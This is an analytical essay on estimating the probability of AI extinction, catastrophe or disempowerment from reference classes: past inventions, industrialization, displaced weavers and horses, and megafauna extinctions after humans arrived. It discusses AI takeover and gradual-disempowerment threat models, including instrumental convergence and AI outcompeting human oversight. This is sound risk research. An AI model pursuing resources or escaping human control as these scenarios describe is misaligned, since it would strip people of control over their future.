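# What Rival Reference Classes Imply About the Probability of AI Catastrophe

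## How a reference class is turned into a probability

Reference-class forecasting means estimating how likely an event is from how often similar events have happened. Insurers and project planners use it routinely, and some researchers have applied it to the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) kills everyone, or leaves people alive but no longer in charge of their own future. Neither has ever happened, so forecasters pick past cases that AI seems to resemble and count how those ended. Some pick earlier technologies, which people feared and survived. Others pick the animals that died out after humans arrived, or the societies that empires colonized. Their estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and much of the difference comes from choices they make before calculating anything.

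A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster thinks the new case belongs to. The base rate is the share of those cases that had the outcome being forecast. Suppose a traveller wants to know whether tomorrow's 7 a.m. flight will leave late. Over the past year, 22% of the airline's flights left late. But this flight is also the first departure of the day, with the aircraft already at the gate, and only 9% of first departures left late. The flight belongs to both classes, and both rates are correct. The traveller could narrow the class further, to first departures from this airport in December snow. That class fits better, but it might contain only six flights, two of them late, and a one-in-three rate from so few flights is weak evidence.

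### The reference class problem

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies, described this difficulty in 1949: one event belongs to many classes, and different classes give it different probabilities. He advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This doesn't fully settle which class to use for the flight. A narrower class fits the flight better but contains fewer cases. There is also more than one way to narrow the class, since "first departures" and "December flights" are both narrower than "all flights" and neither contains the other. For advanced AI, the narrowest class is past arrivals of AI systems far more capable than humans, which has no completed cases and therefore no statistics to use.

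Philosophers have usually treated the reference class problem as a defect of the frequency theory, and often as a fatal one. Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that the rival theories have their own versions of it, and that this includes the subjectivist theory, on which a probability is a person's degree of belief. This matters for AI because any probability of disaster is somebody's degree of belief. If that belief should be based on past frequencies, the believer still has to say which ones. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling probabilities "credences" leaves open which objective considerations ought to constrain them.

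One dissenting paper, *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem. It separates the metaphysical question of what an event's one true probability is from the epistemic question of which class a forecaster should use. It holds that people construct probabilities with models, so there is no single true value to find. That may be right about the metaphysics, but a forecaster who has to write down one number must still pick a model, and the number depends on that choice.

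An insurer with a million policies can check whether its groupings predict well overall and change them if they do not. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can minimize the reference class problem in this way across many predictions but cannot solve it for an individual case. The arrival of superhuman AI looks like an individual case, so these tools probably cannot solve the problem there.

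### Why forecasters start from base rates anyway

The practical argument for base rates comes from psychology. Its best-known illustration dates from the 1970s, when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. About a year in, as Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that none of the others had taken less than seven years or more than ten. Fox's own written estimate had been as optimistic as the rest. The team finished the book eight years later.

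Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky called the two ways of thinking the inside view and the outside view. The inside view builds an estimate from the details of the case, such as the chapters already written and the plan for the others. The outside view sets those details aside and looks at the record of similar cases. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argued that decision makers are too ready to treat a problem as unique, and that the inside view makes them optimistic because it ties the forecast to a plan. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a collection of base rates for the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), Freitas-Groff quotes their claim that the outside view is much more likely to be realistic when people apply both with equal skill. This claim is one of the document's main reasons for starting with reference classes.

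Kahneman called the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke, and his general argument depends instead on the forecaster choosing the reference class properly. The textbook team did this easily, since nobody in the room doubted that other curriculum teams were the right comparison. Railway planners are in a similar position. According to *The outside view*, an online chapter on the method, they typically overestimate demand by 51%, and the researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has built a database of major projects that they can use to correct their estimates.

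Forecasting tournaments, which score large numbers of people on the probabilities they give to questions about world events, provide better evidence than the anecdote does. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues used such tournaments to identify "superforecasters", generalists with top records on short-range questions. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (2022), by Karvetski, Meinel, Tetlock and colleagues, describes a text classifier trained to detect reference classes in forecasters' written reasons. Asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile between June and September 2019, one forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, and another noted that the last such launch had come in 2017. Among 485 forecasters in one tournament, the use of reference classes correlated with accuracy at 0.18. In four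 years of data from another tournament, the correlation was 0.32, the highest for any feature of the writing that the researchers measured.

Those correlations are modest and do not establish the cause. Good forecasters also wrote more, although the use of reference classes predicted accuracy better than length did. Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that a shrewd reading of an unusual leader will sometimes predict better than a crude reference class that groups dissimilar cases. The questions in the first tournament also stayed open for only 97 days on average, after which the answers were known.

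*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) found less benefit for language models. The researchers told four models from 2024 to start from the historical frequency of similar events and then adjust. Over 100 questions, this improved the models' Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) by 0.011 from roughly 0.21, a change the researchers could not distinguish from chance. The instructions for AI forecasting agents in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) still tell them to start with the outside view.

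None of this determines which class a forecaster should use. The essay *Multitudinous outside views* points out that finding "similar events" already requires an idea of similarity, and that if this idea is subjective, the method seems to rest on inside views at every step. Two people who disagree about AI can then each cite the class that suits them, an exchange that critics call reference class tennis.

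### Extinction, catastrophe and disempowerment

A base rate is the rate of a particular outcome, but discussions of AI risk tend to conflate three. Extinction means the death of all humans, or of nearly all humans in studies that set a threshold. Catastrophe, used alone, means the death of a large share of humanity, though studies set different thresholds. Disempowerment means that humans survive but AI systems gain lasting control over their future.

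Different people use "p(doom)" to mean the probability of extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Survey questions can also combine outcomes. One in 2023 asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Someone who answered 10% might have meant a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of disempowerment, or the reverse.

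Extinction is a kind of catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than catastrophe. Disempowerment, as defined above, requires survivors, which rules out extinction, but it can happen with or without mass death. In a hypothetical record of 20 encounters between a stronger and a weaker group, the weaker group survived but permanently lost control of its affairs in 14. It lost more than half its people in five, and in one of those five it died out. The base rates are therefore 70% for disempowerment, 25% for catastrophe and 5% for extinction. Using the 70% figure for extinction would make the risk 14 times too high, even though the cases were counted correctly.

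Freitas-Groff distinguishes human extinction from "takeover", the share of the resources otherwise available to humans that AI ends up controlling. Extinction is narrower than the "existential risk" that many writers discuss, because it excludes permanent disempowerment. Takeover is broader, since AI control of resources could in principle leave humans better off. Takeover is also a share rather than the probability of an event, so the same average can describe different risks. If newcomers capture half the resources in every past case, the average share is 50%. The average is also 50% if they capture everything in half the cases and nothing in the others, but only this second record suggests an even chance of losing everything.

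### Estimating a rate for something that has never happened

We can count past flight delays, but there are no past human extinctions to count. If a reference class has 10 cases, the raw rate of extinction is 0 out of 10, which would mean that extinction is impossible, and hardly anyone believes that. The usual solution is to combine the count with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each possible rate seemed before anyone looked at the cases.

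The standard model treats the cases as independent, each with the same unknown chance *p* of the outcome. A convenient prior is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1−*p*)^(*b*−1). If the outcome occurred in *s* of *n* cases, the probability that the next case will have it is

(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

The numbers *a* and *b* act as counts of imaginary earlier cases with and without the outcome. When *s* is zero, the formula becomes *a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*), which gives a zero-failure estimate.

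Laplace's rule sets *a* and *b* to 1, so that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start. After *n* clean cases it gives a probability of 1/(*n*+2), which for ten cases is 1/12, or 8.3%. The Jeffreys prior sets both numbers to 1/2, which puts more of the initial weight near 0 and near 1. It gives 1/(2*n*+2), which for ten cases is 1/22, or 4.5%. Freitas-Groff uses the Jeffreys prior for the record of past inventions.

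A third formula calculates how high the true rate could be before a clean record would be surprising. If the rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1−*p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 1% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*). For ten cases, 0.01^(1/10) is 0.631, so the limit is 36.9%. Even if a kind of event wiped out humanity that often, there would still be a 1% chance of ten clean cases in a row. This figure needs no prior, but it is an upper limit, and quoting it as a best guess would overstate the Jeffreys estimate about eightfold.

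| Clean cases | Laplace | Jeffreys | Highest rate with a 1% chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 25.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 36.9% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4.5% |

With no cases, the Laplace and Jeffreys priors both give 50%, which is an odd estimate of the probability that a new invention causes extinction. A prior of one in a thousand, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 999, gives 1/1010, or about 0.1%, after ten cases without extinction. The ten cases barely change the estimate, which is more than 80 times lower than the one Laplace's prior gives after the same cases. Freitas-Groff concedes that the extinction estimates from past inventions depend heavily on the prior for this reason.

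Humans could only ever compile a record with no human extinction in it, however large the dangers were, because anyone counting the cases must be alive to count them. How much this should discount the record is disputed, and none of the three formulas accounts for it.

### What the estimator has to choose

Before using any of these formulas, the estimator has to choose the reference class, the unit that counts as one case, the outcome, the time span and the prior. The unit and the time span can change the resulting probability as much as the other choices do, even though they may seem like minor details.

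The first choice is what to count as one case. A historian might sort frightening inventions into 10 broad kinds, or list 100 separate inventions that cover the same history. Neither list contains an extinction. The Jeffreys prior gives a probability of 4.5% per kind and 0.5% per invention, a ninefold gap. Freitas-Groff calculates it both ways. Part of the gap closes if the estimator applies the unit consistently, because a technology that amounts to ten separate inventions brings ten chances of about 0.5%, or close to 5% in total. But the estimator then has to decide how many inventions advanced AI amounts to.

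Some records give a risk per year and others a risk per event. A constant yearly risk *r* adds up over *T* years to 1 − (1−*r*)^*T*, so a risk of 0.1% a year becomes 1.0% over ten years and 4.9% over fifty. Freitas-Groff reports a ten-year risk, a fifty-year risk and a risk per event with no deadline. These should rise in that order but don't always, because it is hard to say what counts as one event. For the comparison with species, Freitas-Groff also assumes that superhuman AI would act faster than humans did, and converts ten or fifty calendar years into an equivalent amount of computation. The size of that conversion comes from a view about how AI works, not from the fossil record.

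## The record of past technologies and of industrialization

The most reassuring comparison for AI is with earlier technology. People have feared many inventions, sometimes with good reason, and none has ended humanity. Advanced AI is an invention, so a forecaster who knows nothing else about it should expect humanity to survive it. Freitas-Groff thinks technology may be the reference class that superhuman AI most obviously fits.

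In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, even if it transforms the economy. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, calls this a "historically grounded default". If this is the default, anyone who expects AI to end differently has to explain how it differs from the inventions people worried about before.

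### Counting the inventions people might have feared

Freitas-Groff made three estimates of how many past technologies could have seemed to threaten extinction. For the first two, Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those that one could imagine leading to something like extinction. The first estimate groups these inventions into distinct kinds, and the second counts each one separately. For the third, Freitas-Groff estimated what share of today's emerging technologies come with plausible claims of extinction risk, then used that share to guess how many past technologies would have looked threatening in their day.

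None of the inventions caused extinction, so the Jeffreys formula gives a probability of *p* = 1/(2*n*+2), where *n* is the number of inventions counted. Rearranging it as *n* = 1/(2*p*) − 1 gives the number of inventions behind each published probability.

| What counts as one case | Implied number of cases | Chance of extinction within 50 years | Highest rate with a 1% chance of a clean record |
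|---|---|---|---|
| A kind of threatening invention | 9 | 5.0% | 40.1% |
| A single threatening invention | 81 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| A past technology, using today's share of threatening ones | 6.9 | 6.3% | 48.7% |

The last column is a check on the recovered counts. It is calculated by putting 9, 81 and 6.9 into the other formula, 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*), and it matches all three of Freitas-Groff's upper limits. The third count is not a whole number, presumably because it is a share multiplied by a total.

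The highest of the three estimates is about ten times the lowest, although all three are based on the same history. Counting dynamite and TNT as separate technologies, instead of grouping them as explosives, lowers the estimated risk from AI without adding any information about AI.

The ten-year estimates are slightly lower, at 4.5%, 0.5% and 5.9%, with implied counts of 10, 91 and about 7.5. The difference comes from sample size rather than from risk building up over time. Fewer inventions have been around for fifty years than for ten, so the fifty-year sample is smaller and its estimate is higher.

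Freitas-Groff suspects that even these figures are too high and suggests treating them as a rough upper bound. The formula starts from a 50% chance of extinction and leaves out everything else we know, including that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years.

These estimates may also be too low, because most inventions on any such list could not have killed everyone, however much they alarmed people. Surviving them is little evidence that we would survive one that could. If only nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens qualify, there are two cases and the Jeffreys estimate is 17%. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology for its irreversible and global risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, and with fifty years of computing for its continuity. A forecaster who keeps only the nuclear comparison has one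 case and an estimate of 25%, and the outcome of that case is still unresolved because the weapons still exist.

### Threats with a measured rate

Freitas-Groff also collects estimates for dangers that researchers have studied with data or physical models, such as asteroids, supernovae and biological attacks. AI can be compared with these because people argue that it, too, could kill everyone. Extinction is also hard to bring about by any means, since nearly everyone has to die at around the same time, so its rate from other causes might give the right order of magnitude for the risk from AI.

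Over fifty years, the highest of these estimates is 0.056% and the weighted average is 0.005%. The lowest estimate from the invention counts is about eleven times that 0.056%.

The 0.056% figure is for bioterrorism. It starts from a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, which assumed that attacks follow a power law, meaning that each doubling of the death toll makes an attack rarer by the same factor. Extending that curve to 8 billion deaths gives a chance of roughly 1 in 90,000 per attack, and about one attack a year for fifty years brings the total to 0.056%. Freitas-Groff's figure is higher than the original because it drops an adjustment that Millett and Snyder-Beattie made by intuition.

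Physical models can support much smaller probabilities than a short list of inventions can. Nine inventions that caused no catastrophe cannot give a Jeffreys estimate below 5%, however safe they were. Asteroids leave craters, and astronomers can track their orbits, so the evidence covers far more time than human history does. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across hitting Earth at about 1 in 1.5 million per century. Freitas-Groff's table lists this figure as a chance per year, which makes the asteroid risk 100 times too high. The error also raises the weighted average somewhat, but it doesn't affect the 0.056% maximum, which comes from bioterrorism.

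Counting by year has a similar effect. If *Homo sapiens* has survived 200,000 years and each year is one clean case, the Jeffreys formula gives 0.00025% a year, or 0.0125% over fifty years. Those years include the whole history of invention, so the same survival record gives 5% if we count kinds of invention and 0.0125% if we count years, a 400-fold difference.

The yearly count suits a hazard like an asteroid strike, which is about as likely in one year as in another. It suits AI less well, because almost none of those years contained a technology that could have killed everyone. The danger from a new technology may also be concentrated around its arrival. For people who expect this, Freitas-Groff recommends using risks per event, which average 0.12%, with a maximum of 0.4%. Choosing between risk per year and risk per event makes a large difference even for a single threat. On the same power-law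 assumption, a wartime biological attack has a 0.0087% chance of killing everyone, but Freitas-Groff counts only six such attacks in two hundred years, so the yearly risk is about 33 times lower.

The way this class selects its members also lowers the estimates. It admits only threats with an empirical estimate and leaves out intuitive estimates for future technologies. Nobody has an empirical estimate for superhuman AI, so it would not qualify. The class includes threats that have no goals, such as asteroids. Freitas-Groff expects these figures to be too low for AI mainly because killing every last person is difficult by accident and easier for something that pursues goals.

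AI might, however, deserve a lower figure than the studied threats, because experts have already vetted those threats and the danger from AI is less well demonstrated. Seven of the yearly estimates also cover not just extinction but a collapse of civilization from which people never recover. These points would not raise the estimate for AI, but they don't show that a goal-directed system belongs in a class made up mostly of accidents and natural disasters.

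### Only survivors can compile the record

Both classes depend at least partly on the fact that humans have survived, and nobody could have recorded human extinction. According to the observer selection objection, people would therefore find no extinction in their past whether their inventions were safe or they were extremely lucky.

Whether the clean record counts as evidence can make a large difference to an estimate. Suppose that each kind of threatening invention carries the same chance of extinction, either 20% or 0.1%, and that both figures seem equally likely at first. The chance of nine inventions in a row without extinction is 13% if the risk is 20%, and 99% if it is 0.1%. Ordinary updating therefore cuts the probability that the risk is 20% from 50% to 12%, and puts the risk from the tenth invention at 2.5%. Someone who thinks the clean record carries no information stays at 50%,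 which makes the risk from the tenth invention 10%.

One reply is that survival is evidence even if nobody could have observed the alternative. Philosophers often illustrate this with a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty marksmen miss. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but can still reasonably conclude that the marksmen probably meant to miss. On this reasoning, humans should update on their survival in the ordinary way, and the 2.5% figure remains valid. The disagreement is about whether to treat one's own existence as something that might not have happened, and more historical data would not resolve it.

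A more practical reply is that selection hides extinctions but not smaller disasters. If inventions often came close to killing everyone, we would expect some of them to have killed a quarter or half of humanity, and none has. This is good evidence about technologies that can kill many people without killing everyone, such as weapons and pathogens. It is weaker evidence about technologies whose failures are either minor or total, as some accounts of AI takeover describe.

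For natural hazards, we can also check the human record against the extinction of other species, including close relatives. Freitas-Groff, using Ord's estimates, puts the yearly extinction risk at about 5 in a million based on how long Neanderthals survived, 0.6 in a million based on *Homo erectus*, and 1 in a million based on a typical mammal species. The estimate from our own species' survival, 2.5 in a million, falls within that range, so selection does not seem to have distorted it much. Inventions allow no such check, because no other species has a comparable record of them.

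Freitas-Groff raises selection mainly as a problem for comparing old risks with new ones. Observers will tend to find that long-standing natural dangers are low, since otherwise no one would be around to observe them. Nuclear weapons and synthetic biology appeared only a few decades ago and have had little time to eliminate observers, so selection should barely affect estimates of their risk.

### How often inventions transform society

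People survive technological transformations, so the historical record includes some, and the choice of prior matters less. Freitas-Groff counts changes on the scale of writing or the Industrial Revolution as transformative. The estimated chance that an invention brings about such a change within fifty years is 17.8% (upper limit 53.7%) among inventions that might have seemed potentially transformative beforehand, and 1.25% (upper limit 5.1%) among all historic inventions.

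Most of the fourteenfold gap comes from the choice of which failures to count. The higher figure also relies on judging which inventions would have looked promising at the time, when we already know which ones succeeded. Freitas-Groff uses these rates as a rough substitute for the share of resources that AI might control, while conceding that a probability of transformation is quite different. A technology can transform society and still leave people in charge of it, as writing did.

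### Industrialization as a class of one or two

AI may be a bigger change than most of the inventions on those lists. Narayanan puts it on the scale of the Industrial Revolution in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference. The adoption of farming is the only other clearly comparable change. Humanity survived both, so the Jeffreys estimate for extinction is 25% if industrialization is the only case and 17% if farming is included. The 99% upper limits are 99% and 90%, respectively. With so few cases, the estimate depends nearly entirely on the prior, so industrialization provides almost no evidence about the probability of extinction.

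We can learn more about welfare and power from the record of industrialization. The Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) summarizes research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson on British cotton weavers. Machines took over spinning first, which made thread cheaper and helped the weavers. Then factories adopted power looms, and the pay and working conditions of handloom weavers got worse. The economist David Ricardo had thought machines were bound to benefit workers, but he changed his mind after seeing what happened to the weavers.

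British workers as a whole did better than the weavers, but their wages rose slowly. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Living standards later rose far above their pre-industrial level. A forecaster who asks whether industrialization made workers better off will get a different answer for the first sixty years than for the first two hundred.

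The losses were larger in some places that industrialized late. By Paul Bairoch's estimates, India produced about a quarter of the world's manufactures in 1750 and less than 2% in 1900, while China's share fell from about a third to 6%. These are shares of a growing total, so they overstate the fall in output. British rule also contributed to India's decline, so it is hard to say how much of the decline machinery caused.

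Working horses lost their role almost completely. The Lemelson Foundation's *Are Robots Really Coming For Our Jobs?* describes photographs of New York streets full of horses and pedestrians in 1910 and full of cars by 1930. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Earlier technology had increased demand for horses, because railways and growing cities created more hauling for them to do, but their numbers collapsed once engines could do nearly all of their work.

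The base rate depends on whose outcomes the estimator counts. Humanity as a whole stayed in control through both farming and industrialization, but the handloom weavers and horses whose work machines took over did badly. Humanity's good record seems like the right comparison if AI takes over only some human work, though its position starts to look more like the weavers' if AI takes over nearly all of it. People would still be able to vote and own property, which horses never could, and much of the disagreement about this reference class is over how long those advantages would last.

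### Whether people did well because their labour was needed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that technology has usually served people because economies and governments could not run without them, and that this would not last with advanced AI. In the US, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of output for over a century and consumer spending is about 70%, so firms mostly produce what people want and people can afford to buy it. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them reasons to fund schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police.

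In their argument, people lose influence without any AI system rebelling. AI becomes a cheaper substitute for most human work, including the thinking that earlier machines left to people. Firms and states that keep humans in charge fall behind those that don't. As governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies rather than from workers, they have less reason to listen to citizens. Laws and elections might counteract this, but the companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence both.

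Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe form of this result. People might stay rich while losing most of their influence over the economy, or they might become unable to afford land, energy and other necessities because AI systems outbid them. The paper includes a simple model in which wages rise during partial automation, then collapse before automation is complete. The weavers' pay followed a similar path, rising after machines took over spinning and falling after machines took over weaving too.

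Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain necessary. When a machine takes over a task, the product gets cheaper and people move to tasks machines can't yet do. They think this could continue even if AI eventually does everything people do at work today, and that a growing share of jobs would consist of supervising AI. They also expect this automation to take decades. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work.

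The slow spread of electricity is good evidence against a sudden economic transformation, but weak evidence against the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, which is also gradual. *AI is not normal technology* similarly argues, against Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI's effects might arrive gradually at first even if AI is a different kind of thing from earlier technologies. A long transition would give people more time to respond, but that would help only if they still had enough influence to do so.

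The idea that people will move to new tasks is more directly relevant. After the Industrial Revolution, they moved from physical work towards mental work. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* asks what they would move to once machines can do the mental work as well. Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer is supervision, so their argument depends heavily on whether supervised AI can compete with unsupervised AI. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI work will be too fast, extensive and complicated for people to oversee, and that firms that insist on overseeing it will lose business.

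Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in effect, that society sets the rules of competition. Regulators already restrict medical devices, and they added circuit breakers to stock markets after the Flash Crash of 2010, to which automated trading seems to have contributed. They write in their guide that keeping AI under control doesn't seem particularly hard, and that the long path from a new capability to its use gives people many chances to intervene. The stock market example supports them, since trading was already much too fast for humans to follow. But the regulators in 2010 worked for a government that depended on human taxpayers and voters, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that this dependence will weaken.

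Past technologies can't show who is right about what happens when human labour is no longer necessary, because it remained necessary through all of them. The closest substitute is evidence from states that need their citizens less than usual. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to their people, and *The Intelligence Curse* bases its whole argument on the same comparison. This evidence is suggestive, but there are exceptions such as Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil and has stayed one. Oil states also still need human police and officials, so they are only a partial test of the theory.

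A forecaster can still use the record of past technologies by estimating the risk separately for the case where human labour stays necessary and the case where it does not. Suppose, for illustration, that each case has a 50% chance, and that the good record justifies a 1% chance of disempowerment if labour stays necessary. If labour stops being necessary, the record provides no basis for an estimate. A 5% chance of disempowerment in that case makes the total 3%, and an 80% chance makes it about 40%. The part based on the record is only half a percentage point of either total.

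Both sides say that their view depends on how AI progresses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI will progress without interruption. Narayanan says that the normal-technology framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. The earlier guide adds that if the framework is wrong, it is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

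Kulveit and colleagues also propose measurements that could inform the dispute early enough to matter, including labour's and AI's shares of output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A sustained fall in labour's share from its usual 60% would mean that the condition present in every earlier case had begun to disappear, but it would not prove them right, since people might still control the AI and receive the profits.

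## Species displaced by humans and other newcomers

No earlier technology was smarter than its users, so the history of invention includes no case of humans meeting something more capable than themselves. Other animals have had that experience with humans. Freitas-Groff quotes the best-known version of this comparison, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom writes that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws but humans have cleverer brains, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. He argues that if machines surpass people in general intelligence, humanity's fate will depend on the machines in the same way.

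Gorillas depend on humans, but they have not died out. To get a probability of extinction from the comparison, we need to know how often species disappear after a more capable one arrives. Freitas-Groff thinks the animal record is relevant because most arguments about AI risk concern intelligence in general. According to one of them, instrumental convergence, an intelligent agent with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and acquire resources. If that is true of AI, it should also be true of intelligent animals, and the species around them should have suffered as a result.

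### How many species disappeared after humans arrived

Freitas-Groff's highest figures are for megafauna, usually defined as animals weighing more than about 45 kg. After humans arrived, 50% of megafauna species and 67% of megafauna genera (groups of closely related species) went extinct. Freitas-Groff also lists a 34% loss among large and medium-sized mammals, and a projection that 16% of all mammal species will go extinct within 100 years.

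The 50% and the 67% both come from Barnosky's *Megafauna Biomass Tradeoff as a Driver of Quaternary and Future Extinctions*, which dates the losses to between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. *Megafauna extinctions in the late-Quaternary are linked to human range expansion* (Lemoine and colleagues, 2023) supports the 50% and the 34%. It finds that about half of mammal species over 45 kg, and about a third of those over 9 kg, have disappeared in the past 120,000 years. The 16% is much less secure, because it is a forecast from each species' current conservation status. Fewer than 2% of mammal species have died out since 1500, so extinctions would have to accelerate sharply for the forecast to come true.

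These averages hide large differences by size and place. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that 46 of 57 species (81%) of plant-eating mammals weighing a tonne or more went extinct. Very few species weighing 1 to 9 kg did. Losses were moderate in Africa and southern Asia and much heavier in the Americas. *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny* reports that Australia lost nearly 90% of its land species over 44 kg.

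The estimate therefore depends on which animals we compare ourselves with. *Destructive by nature?* (Cardini, 2025) counts almost 180 large species lost. Most were mammals, and their number is only about 3% of the roughly 6,000 mammal species alive today. Adult humans are heavy enough to count as megafauna, and like other megafauna they reproduce slowly. But weight mattered largely because people hunted big animals for food, and AI would not hunt people for that reason. If AI harmed people by taking over land and energy, mammals that are losing their habitat today would be a closer comparison.

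### Whether people caused the losses

Climate was also changing when many of these animals disappeared. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025), a review of 360 papers, finds that scientists are still deeply divided over the cause. It cites a 2018 survey in which ecologists mostly blamed humans, while archaeologists and palaeobiologists tended to see the question as unresolved.

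Svenning and colleagues make a strong case against climate as the main cause. Earlier glacial cycles were at least as severe, yet none killed off large animals while sparing small ones. The extinctions also happened at different times in different places. On land that no earlier human species had reached, all the well-dated extinctions happened around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. Losses were lightest where animals had lived alongside our ancestors the longest. When Lemoine and colleagues compared statistical models of the global pattern of extinctions, those that included human factors outperformed every model based on climate alone.

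The best evidence that climate caused the megafauna declines comes from North America. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, estimated past populations from radiocarbon dates and found that megafauna numbers tracked the climate and showed no relationship to human numbers. Critics replied that no accurate measure of population exists for that period, but Stewart and colleagues stood by the finding in a 2022 response. Even if their measure is sound, hunting could still have been responsible, because light but steady hunting can shrink populations of animals that breed slowly. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, had already analysed the same data and linked three cases to hunting, five to climate and one to both.

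Two studies from July 2026 disagree about how much we can infer from archaeological sites about early American hunting. Ben Potter, James Chatters and colleagues examined 50 sites from Alaska to South America and estimated that early Americans got 83% to 88% of their food from giant plant-eaters such as mammoths and ground sloths. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere* reports that they also found that extinctions moved south in step with human arrival. Metin Eren and colleagues reviewed all 15 North American sites where tools of the Clovis people, who lived there about 13,000 years ago, lie with the remains of mammoths or their relatives. They could not rule out that people had scavenged the animals, according to Archaeology Magazine's *Did Clovis People Hunt Large Animals?* (2026).

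Eren's team still thinks Clovis people probably did both, according to Popular Archaeology's *Were Clovis foragers in Late Pleistocene North America big-game hunters*. Their study weakens one kind of evidence for hunting but adds none for climate. Direct evidence of hunting is scarcest in Australia, the continent with the heaviest losses. Svenning and colleagues know of no kill sites there. *Australia’s First Peoples* re-examines bones and teeth once thought to show hunting or butchery, and describes firm evidence of contact between people and the extinct animals as controversial.

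This dispute affects the AI estimate less than one might expect. If people contributed to only four in nine extinctions, as Broughton and Weitzel's results suggest, the 50% rate falls to 22%. That reduction may be too large, because an extinction can have two causes. Cardini points out that most of these animals had survived earlier climate swings, so human pressure could have been decisive even if climate had weakened them. Venugopal, Timmermann and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Coupled climate-human drivers of Late Quaternary megafaunal decline*, which simulated about 2,000 mammal species. In their model, the harsh climate of the last ice age set up the decline, and the spread of modern humans turned it into extinction.

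### One newcomer or 450

The hundreds of species behind the 50% figure all faced the same newcomer, humans. They therefore provide only one case of what a newcomer does, and it may be an unusual one. Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans are also clever, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that they caused.

Freitas-Groff therefore calculates the average share of megafauna species that a clever species eliminates. Humans eliminated 50% and the other seven living great ape species eliminated none, so the average across all eight is 6.25%. Across about 450 primate species, the average is 0.11%. Counting genera instead of species gives averages of 12.5% for the four great ape genera and about 0.69% for the 72 primate genera.

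| What went extinct | When humans arrive | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species (projected) | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

The highest figure in the table is about 1,900 times the lowest, mostly because the columns use different divisors and so address different questions. The first column shows what happens to other species when humans arrive, and the last shows what a primate species usually does to other species.

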